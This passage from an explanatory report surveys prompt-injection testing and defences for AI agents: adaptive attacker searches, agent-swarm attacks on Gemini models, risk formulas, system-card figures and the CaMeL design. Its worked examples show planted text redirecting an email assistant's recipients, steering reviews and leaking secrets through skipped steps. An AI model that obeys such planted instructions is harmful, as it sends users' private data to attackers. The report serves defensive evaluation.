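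*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of injection testing, points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning it usually means that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack for it. Security specialists often mean that the attacker revises the attack based on the results of earlier attempts. The contestants were adaptive only in the second sense, because nobody had told them about the defences. Knowing the defence can make a large difference. On one model, the search against MELON succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge.

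An adaptive test can also miss a weakness. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, tried an automated attacker from another research group. For most combinations of model and defence, that attacker never had even a partial success to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues make the more general point that no experiment can prove a defence robust, only that serious attempts to break it failed.

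Errors in scoring can have the opposite effect. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the automated attacker earned a high score without achieving anything that mattered. Nasr and colleagues also found that language models could be unreliable judges. A test therefore needs a success criterion that somebody can check, such as whether the agent sent the email.

### What a real attacker can afford

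Defenders can reply that few real attackers resemble those in the study. An outsider who emails the estate agency may not know which filter it uses, can't see the filter's confidence score, and can't send 800 test messages without someone noticing. Several layers of defence would make an attack harder, and monitoring might stop it early. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

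That assumption is sensible when judging a defence in general, but the attacker's effort matters when estimating risk, because an attacker is unlikely to spend €50,000 to steal bank details worth €5,000. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring robustness by the amount of computation an attack needs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of testing tools, records the number of queries, the time and the computation. It also separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, which matters because an attack that takes a week to find but works on a thousand companies takes little effort per victim.

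The number of attempts attackers needed offers defenders only limited reassurance. In the successful AgentDojo searches, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. The most efficient contestant needed about 50 queries. An outsider would find it hard to send 50 suspicious emails to one employee, but could practise on a private copy of the same product and send only the version that worked.

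It is less clear whether practice on one system helps against another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which attacks that people devised in another public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These results support the defenders' reply, at least for attackers who only copy what worked elsewhere.

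Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested newer models with a stronger attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, sixteen cooperating agents had up to 320 queries between them to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted when Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable model in the test, ran the attack.

| Target model | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for the whole budget |
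|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted far better than the others, but the attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios by the end. Its resistance also depended on the attacker's ability. When the three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted every time for 150 queries. A company could reasonably conclude for now that it is safe from attackers who have only weaker models, but it would have to reconsider once stronger models became widely available.

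These results don't apply directly to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences for the Gemini models in these tests, and most of the unwanted actions were harmless in themselves. They chose harmless actions to test whether a model keeps to the user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises and refuses something dangerous. A model might resist a request to send bank details more often than one to record somebody's blood pressure. But they argue that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

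A limit on queries per target also does not account for what an attacker learns from other targets. In one experiment, Argon began with no stored strategies and attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target resisted for 150 queries in 35% of scenarios when Argon started afresh each time, but in only 5% when Argon could keep a record of strategies that had worked earlier. An organised group that attacks many companies would have the same advantage, even if each company allowed it only a few attempts.

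### Layers, monitoring and defences outside the model

The AgentDojo results also provide some evidence about layers. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injection, and Nasr and colleagues tested both models with the same external defences. For the six other than MELON, replacing Llama with MetaSecAlign changed the search's success rate by at most four percentage points. However, the median number of queries before a success rose from between 14 and 45 to between 37 and 93. The attacker had to work roughly two to three times as hard for nearly the same result. (The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.)

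Those are small numbers for an automated attacker with a private copy, but they could matter to a company that blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages. The experiments did not test the effect of such monitoring, so the defenders' argument about it remains plausible. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and recommend filters as a limited part of a broader defence.

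Kurakin and colleagues ran a small test with Google's external defences switched on. Their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, while an older public attack succeeded in 2. The external defences may partly explain the low success rate, but we can't tell how much because the scenarios, the attacking model and the budget all differed from the main test. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should use several kinds of defence rather than rely only on training the model.

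Other tests in 2026 found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, among others. Fixed attacks had low success rates against these defences, but adaptive attacks had rates of up to 50%. This is lower than in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but the two can't be compared directly because the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Running every attack on all 420 cases would have cost too much. The researchers were also proposing a defence of their own.

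*MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, along with the developers' own test against an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings. It reports that attacks succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% of the time on a set of longer ones. The attacker designed one type of injection for this filter, which makes the test stricter than reusing old attacks, but a more persistent attacker might do better.

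Defences that ordinary software enforces have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets planted in the system. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that such a filter can protect planted secrets. The estate agency would find it harder to build one, because it can't easily list every piece of private information in a mailbox and every form in which the model might write it.

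Progent checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it independently with a small open model. Progent reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The rate for the new attack was probably lower because the attack was weak. It used a single template, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger, optimised attack remains to be tried.

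Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because these designs would inherently have blocked the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve results therefore provide little evidence about that approach, which restricts what injected text can do without requiring the model to recognise it.

### What a test plan must state

A test result is useful to a defender only if the plan behind it specifies the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the goal and the cost to normal use. The estate agency's plan for its email assistant might contain these entries, with invented numbers:

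| Item | What to specify | The agency's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows about the defence and sees after each attempt | Knows which filter the agency uses, and has a private copy of the assistant whose answers are visible |
| Number of attempts | Queries per scenario, fresh starts, and whether lessons carry over | 300 practice queries in each of 50 scenarios, three fresh starts, notes kept throughout, then five emails to the real system |
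| Goal | The exact event that counts as a success, and the record that proves it | The mail server's log shows tenants' bank details going to an outside address |
| Cost to normal use | Ordinary work completed with and without the defence, and any delay | 200 requests from staff, run both ways |

The agency should assume that the attacker knows the defence, even if it keeps the product's name secret. This rule from cryptography is usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. The name can leak when employees change jobs or suppliers name their customers, and anyone can study many of the available filters. The attacker may also learn from what it sees after each attempt. When Kurakin and colleagues let one of their weaker attackers read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which Argon resisted fell from 100% to 92%.

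The number of attempts has to appear next to the result, because another tester can check and extend a claim like "no success within 300 queries per scenario" but not one like "the filter blocks injections". The plan should also separate practice from the real attack, because the agency can limit how many emails it accepts from one sender but not how often an attacker practises elsewhere.

The attacker's goal in a test should correspond to a loss. Making an assistant print a harmless word is a convenient way to test whether it obeys planted text, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would email bank details or whether another countermeasure would stop the email. The test plan also has to say whether an attack counts only if the assistant finishes the user's task. The contest had this rule because a victim who gets a normal answer is less likely to notice anything. In their main results,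 Nasr and colleagues considered only whether the attacker's task was completed.

*PIPETTE* distinguishes benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, from utility under attack, the share it completes when there is one. A filter that shuts the assistant down whenever it detects something suspicious could have high benign utility but low utility under attack. An attacker could then stop the agency's work just by sending suspicious emails.

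With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard prevented the agent from completing 35 of every 100 ordinary tasks and stopped the search in 29 of every 100 scenarios. The agency would lose work every day but benefit only when somebody attacked. Before it sees the results, it should decide how much lost work it will accept.

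## Measuring the risk that remains after a countermeasure

Once the estate agency has tested a filter, it knows roughly what share of attacks still get through, but it also needs to know how much risk that leaves. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) proposes a formula for this residual risk and fills it in with results from 12,180 trials on seven language models. CIA+TA stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional goals of computer security, plus trust and autonomy. The study covers errors of reasoning, such as when a model repeats a false claim that somebody planted in the prompt.

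### A formula for residual risk

The calculation starts with a raw score for each weakness:

*R* = *E* × *I* × *κ*

*E* is exploitability, the share of attacks that succeed without a countermeasure. *I* is impact, and *κ* is supposed to reflect how susceptible a particular kind of model is. Aydin then stretches the raw scores onto a scale from 0 to 10:

Inherent risk = 10 × (*R* − lowest *R*) / (highest *R* − lowest *R*)

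The effectiveness of a countermeasure, *ME*, is the proportion by which it lowers the attack success rate:

*ME* = 1 − (success rate with the countermeasure / success rate without it)

Residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − *ME*)

If a countermeasure halves the success rate, *ME* is 0.5 and the residual risk is half the inherent risk. If it raises the success rate, *ME* is negative and the residual risk is higher than the inherent risk. Being able to show this increase is an advantage of the formula. AIVSS, for example, can't show it, because its mitigation factor never exceeds 1.

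| Weakness | What the model does | Median attack success | Inherent risk | Median *ME* | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority hallucination | Invents references | 93.1% | 9.33 | 0.00 | 9.34 |
| Context poisoning | Shifts its position during a slanted conversation | 86.7% | 8.91 | 0.08 | 8.23 |
| Goal misalignment | Meets neither of two conflicting goals | 66.7% | 5.65 | 0.00 | 5.65 |
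| Identity confusion | Claims a role or qualification it doesn't have | 21.7% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Source interference | Repeats a planted false claim | 55.9% | 5.21 | −0.32 | 6.87 |
| Cognitive overflow | Buries the important points in a long answer | 93.3% | 10.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Attention hijacking | Changes its advice because of emotional wording | 94.4% | 9.64 | 0.02 | 9.41 |

The inherent risk in this formula is a rescaled attack success rate. *E* is the median success rate across the seven models, and *κ* is the 75th percentile of those rates divided by the median, so their product is the 75th percentile. Aydin sets the impact at 1 for every weakness, so an invented reference counts the same as a planted falsehood about encryption. The result therefore doesn't reflect how often attacks occur or how much harm a successful one would do.

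The new scale also makes the scores misleading. Identity confusion has an inherent risk of 0, although 21.7% of the attacks succeeded. Its countermeasure was the most effective in the study, but the formula doesn't reflect this because a score of 0 can't fall. Each score depends on what else is on the list. Without identity confusion, source interference would have the lowest raw score, and its residual risk would drop from 6.87 to 0 even though the countermeasure made it worse. Goal misalignment would drop from 5.65 to 0.9. A company would do better to compare the success rates directly.

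### One countermeasure on seven models

*Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) describes the trials in more detail. The countermeasure was a short instruction placed before the attack, with different wording for each weakness. It told the model to reason before answering and to check important information. Aydin adapted it from a three-minute lesson for people. In a trial with 151 participants, those who took the lesson scored 65.3% on security decisions, and the others scored 57.4%.

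The models responded much less evenly. In the next table, 1 means the instruction removed the problem, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative number means it made the problem worse.

| Weakness | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4.1 nano | Kimi K2 | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral Saba | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity confusion | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
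| Context poisoning | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Source interference | −0.42 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.15 | −1.35 | −0.37 |
| Attention hijacking | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.70 | −0.18 |
| Goal misalignment (feedback task) | 0.32 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −2.71 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

The instruction made six models more susceptible to source interference and left the seventh unchanged. Mistral Saba adopted 30.3% of the planted claims without the instruction and 71.2% with it, an increase of 135%. Aydin presents this as the largest harmful effect, but Kimi K2's deviation from the target on the feedback task nearly quadrupled, which is a larger increase.

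The residual risk scores hide these differences because they use the median effect. For attention hijacking, the median of 0.02 gives a residual risk of 9.41. If the calculation used each model's own result with the same inherent risk, Kimi K2 would score 0.4 and Mistral Saba 16.4, which exceeds the scale's intended maximum of 10. A company using either model would therefore learn little about its own risk from the score of 9.41.

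Aydin suggests that the instruction backfired because the models couldn't follow it. A model told to "verify facts against context" has nothing to check against if the context contains the falsehood, and it may treat the planted claim as more credible. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Aydin also describes the instruction as a reminder that basic facts about cryptography don't change with context, which is nearly the opposite advice. Aydin tested only one wording for each weakness, so a better one might have helped.

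### What the 12,180 trials amount to

The large total comes mostly from repetition. Aydin used 22 topics, scenarios or prompts and ran each version 30 times on each model. With the instruction, each model's source-interference rate comes from 150 answers about five topics. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model responds to it, but not how it would respond to other topics. Aydin reports that the harmful effects are statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for these prompts but doesn't show that the effects extend to others.

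Aydin, the study's only author, automated most of the scoring. For example, a program checked whether each reference existed, and another measure counted emotional words. Aydin measured source interference as the share of planted claims that the model "echoed" in its answer. This share might include claims that the model repeated only to reject, and an instruction to verify claims would make such rejections more common. Aydin doesn't explain how the scoring distinguished rejecting a claim from accepting it, so the backfire could partly be a measurement error. Aydin released the logs, so someone could settle this by reading a sample of the answers.

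The two papers also give different values for authority hallucination. The detailed results have a median effect of 0.58, while the risk assessment uses 0.00, probably because it leaves out answers in which the model gave no references. With 0.58, the residual risk would be 3.9 instead of 9.34. Under the deployment levels that Aydin offers as an illustration, a score of 3.9 allows standard deployment, while 9.34 requires further countermeasures. Which value to use depends on whether the company considers a refusal to give references a success.

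The attacks were prepared prompts, and no attacker revised them after a failure. The models had no tools or private data, so a successful attack harmed nobody. The trials are therefore weak evidence about the risk to any real system, but they give a company good reason to test a countermeasure on the model it uses. Aydin recommends a special review whenever a countermeasure raises the attack success rate by more than 20%. That rule would have flagged the source-interference instruction on five of the seven models.

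### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Developers now report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes, and other developers. The benchmark extends a public contest, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

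An attack on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in a single attempt and a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own and its competitors' models. It tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some, and this difference would favour the competitors. However, the attacks were fixed, and the re-test of twelve defences showed that a fixed test can reveal little.

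Anthropic also ran tests in which attackers refined their attempts. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and tested probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, Shade had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers and tested "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting.

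| Setting and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 200 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
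| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 10 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

As in Aydin's trials, the countermeasure's effect varied by model. In coding, the probes cut successful attempts by 68% for Opus 5 but by only 9% for Mythos 5. The measured effect can also depend on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. For Opus 4.8 in coding, the probes stopped 70% of the successful attempts but protected only 8 of the 23 vulnerable scenarios.

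The browser results are the most impressive. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts them with OpenAI's statement that the problem may never have a complete solution. The test is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would be consistent with up to about 2.3% of situations being vulnerable, at a 95% confidence level. But Anthropic selected the environments, and it doesn't say whether the testers could adjust their attacks to auto mode. Safeguards also vary in quality. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

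OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an internal test with GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker. Indirect injection attempts succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the model may resist this attacker better than an unfamiliar one.

The choice of test can even reverse a ranking of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for how often attacks succeeded against the three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 20.0% after 15 attempts, and Luna the least, with 43.9%. A company choosing between them would need to know which test more closely resembles its own use.

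### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even with a success rate of *p* = 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes *k* = 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

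The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that a failure says nothing about the next attempt. Suppose instead that half of all situations are immune and that attempts succeed 2% of the time in the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is now

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98^100) = 43%

In an immune situation, an attacker will fail no matter how many times they try. A company's real risk in this example is therefore either 0 or 87%, not 63% or 43%. The attempts are independent only within each situation, because across all situations a long run of failures suggests that the target is immune.

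Published results show the same pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula column is calculated from the published single-attempt or average rate.

| Test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
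| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, computer use without safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

This is clearest in the last row, where all of the successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one of the fourteen scenarios. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario succeeded. A developer could learn more from studying it than from lowering the average.

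The formula can also give too low a result because it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from failures, as the cooperating agents in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments did. Such an attacker's hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. Safeguards that work well against one attempt can also be much less effective against many. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them.

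Some attackers don't need to repeat an attack because, as Anthropic points out, one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of victims is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The average may be misleading here too, because most pages might compromise no agents while an occasional one compromises thousands.

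### From a success rate to a yearly loss

A success rate covers only part of what the estate agency has to estimate.

| What the agency needs to know | Where a figure could come from | Can a developer's laboratory test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often an attempt succeeds, and in how many situations | Tests with and without the countermeasure | Yes, for the attacks and settings tested |
| How often attackers try | Mail logs, incident records, judgement | No |
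| How many attempts go unnoticed | Practice attacks on the agency's own monitoring | No |
| What a successful attack can reach | The assistant's data and permissions | No |
| What the damage costs | Legal advice, past incidents, judgement | No |

The agency can test the third and fourth items itself because they depend on how it has set up the assistant. No test can measure how often criminals will try or how many tenants would leave after a leak. The agency could express the cost as a range, as the legal advisory firm did in its loss simulation.

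Suppose two attackers a year target the agency, a third of successful attacks reach the bank details, and a leak costs €100,000. (All of these figures are invented, and each attacker stops after one success.) Half of all situations are vulnerable, with a 2% success rate per attempt. If the agency notices and blocks an attacker after five attempts, the chance that an attacker succeeds is ½ × (1 − 0.98^5), or 4.8%. The expected loss is then

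2 × 0.048 × ⅓ × €100,000 = €3,200 a year

If each attacker can make 100 attempts unnoticed, the chance rises to 43% and the expected loss to €28,900.

The agency can buy one of two filters. Filter A halves the success rate in every vulnerable situation. Filter B makes half of the vulnerable situations immune and does nothing for the rest.

| Countermeasure | Average success per attempt | Yearly loss with 5 attempts | Yearly loss with 100 attempts |
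|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | €3,200 | €28,900 |
| Filter A | 0.5% | €1,600 | €21,100 |
| Filter B | 0.5% | €1,600 | €14,500 |

Both filters halve the average success rate, so Aydin's formula would give each an effectiveness of 0.5 and halve the residual risk. That estimate is about right for five attempts. For 100 attempts, Filter A reduces the loss by only 27%, because the attacker has enough tries to make up for the lower rate. The agency should therefore ask the seller how many test scenarios the filter protected completely, as well as how many attempts it stopped.

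In this example, good monitoring lowers the loss more than either filter. It also makes the average a better guide, because the two ways of calculating hardly differ over five attempts. But the five-attempt limit doesn't apply to attackers who practice on a private copy of the assistant.

All the losses in the table are proportional to the number of attackers. With 20 attackers a year instead of two, every loss would be ten times as high, and the agency might be willing to pay ten times as much for the same filter. Expanding the laboratory test from 50 scenarios to 500 would not help the agency decide whether two or 20 is closer to the true number of attackers.

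## CaMeL: a design that limits what injected text can do

The estate agency doesn't know how many attackers will target its assistant next year, but it can limit what each of them gains if the model follows planted instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, presents a design for this called CaMeL. It assumes that a model reading an email may follow an attacker's instructions, and uses ordinary software to restrict what can happen as a result.

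### Two models, an interpreter and a policy

CaMeL builds on an idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and selects which tools to use. A quarantined model processes emails and files but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output and can refer to it only by a label, such as "email summary 1".

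CaMeL's developers found a gap in this pattern. Suppose an employee wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans an email, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. A planted instruction could make it return the attacker's address, which would send the document to the wrong person without changing the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claims strong guarantees.

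CaMeL closes the gap by tracking data as well as separating the models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It knows which tools exist but hasn't seen any emails or files.
2. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a set form, such as an email address.
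3. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. Policies are ordinary Python functions, so no model can talk them into an exception.

### One request from start to finish

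The CaMeL paper uses the example of Bob's document. The employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the notes. A simplified program for this might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
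document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an outsider has added a sentence to the notes. The next table shows what happens with three such sentences under a policy that lets the system send a document only to people with permission to read it.

| Planted sentence | What the quarantined model might do | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole mailbox to an outside address | Try to obey | It has no tools, and the program has no line that forwards a mailbox |
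| Bob has a new address (the attacker's) | Return the attacker's address | The policy refuses to send, because the attacker may not read the document |
| Bob wanted the payroll file | Return "payroll" | The policy refuses if Bob may not read the payroll file; otherwise he receives the wrong document |

In the second case, the interpreter can't detect that the address is false. It records only that the address came from the notes, as Bob's real address would have. A policy that refused every address from the notes would therefore block legitimate requests too. Willison describes a compromise in which the assistant sends to known addresses automatically and asks the user to approve any others. If the employee had typed Bob's address into the request, the program would have used that address and the planted sentence would have had no effect.

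### The AgentDojo tests

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used for most of their injection tests. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. One task is to pay a bill, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to another account. The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

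(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 tests

A later version increases the number of attacker goals in the office from six to 14, which brings the total to 949 tests. After each test, a program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might mislead it too.

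*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 949 tests to systems in which one agent passes work to several others. It compared no defence, CaMeL on each agent, and multi-CaMeL, an extension it introduces. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
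| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most informative, because the attacks often worked on these models without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so the test can't show what protection CaMeL adds to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt.

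These tests used a fixed set of attacks, which would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter. It matters less for CaMeL, because rewording an injection can't give the quarantined model access to tools. An adaptive attacker would instead look for mistakes in the interpreter or the policies, and AgentDojo's standard attacks don't test for those.

An agent can resist attacks simply by doing nothing. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of its low attack success rate came from runs that left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of 5,581 such runs, the agent made at most two tool calls, typically fetching some information and then stopping.

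### The cost in finished work and computing

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on the original version of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, finished 59. CaMeL's code had to be adapted for the test, which may have caused some of the failures.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss on AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. But they ran CaMeL without policies, which reduce usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company that wants protection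 against altered addresses needs those checks, so it should expect a larger loss than Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

The privileged model also has to be good at programming. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them small enough for a company to run cheaply on its own computers, and CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. The quarantined model can be weaker, and Willison points out that a company could run it locally and rent only the privileged model, whose supplier would then never see the company's emails.

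CaMeL also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs but can't add a branch. CaMeL also checks every tool call against the policies.

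These guarantees depend on the interpreter working correctly and on the request really coming from the user. The second condition failed in SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw from June 2026, where the attacker's text arrived through a link as if the employee had typed it. CaMeL would presumably have treated that text as the user's request and planned accordingly, leaving only its policies to stop the attack.

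CaMeL's guarantees don't cover whether what the user reads is true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test of a related system with the same limit. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended a different one, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The system's developers reply that their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. This is reasonable, since a travel assistant that hid all reviews would be of little use, but a traveller could still act on the false recommendation. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using false data instead of instructions succeeded against CaMeL in 23.1% of cases.

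An answer can also leak data, as the image in EchoLeak did, so the policy would have to cover the display of answers as well as tools such as email.

Secrets can leak indirectly too. Suppose a program sends an email only if a customer's bank balance exceeds a certain amount. The email's arrival reveals something about the balance even if the email doesn't mention it. CaMeL blocks this simple case, but Garby and colleagues found a version that it misses, in which the secret determines whether the program skips a step. The interpreter tags the values that a step changes, but a skipped step changes nothing, so no tag records the secret's influence. They also found that CaMeL's software for retrying failed programs could reveal a secret one bit at a time, through whether the policy blocked each attempt. An attacker can't write the program, so they could exploit either leak only if the privileged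 model wrote a suitable one. Still, a company with very sensitive data shouldn't treat CaMeL's tracking as complete, and its developers acknowledge that a formal proof hasn't been done yet.

### Policies and the people who approve exceptions

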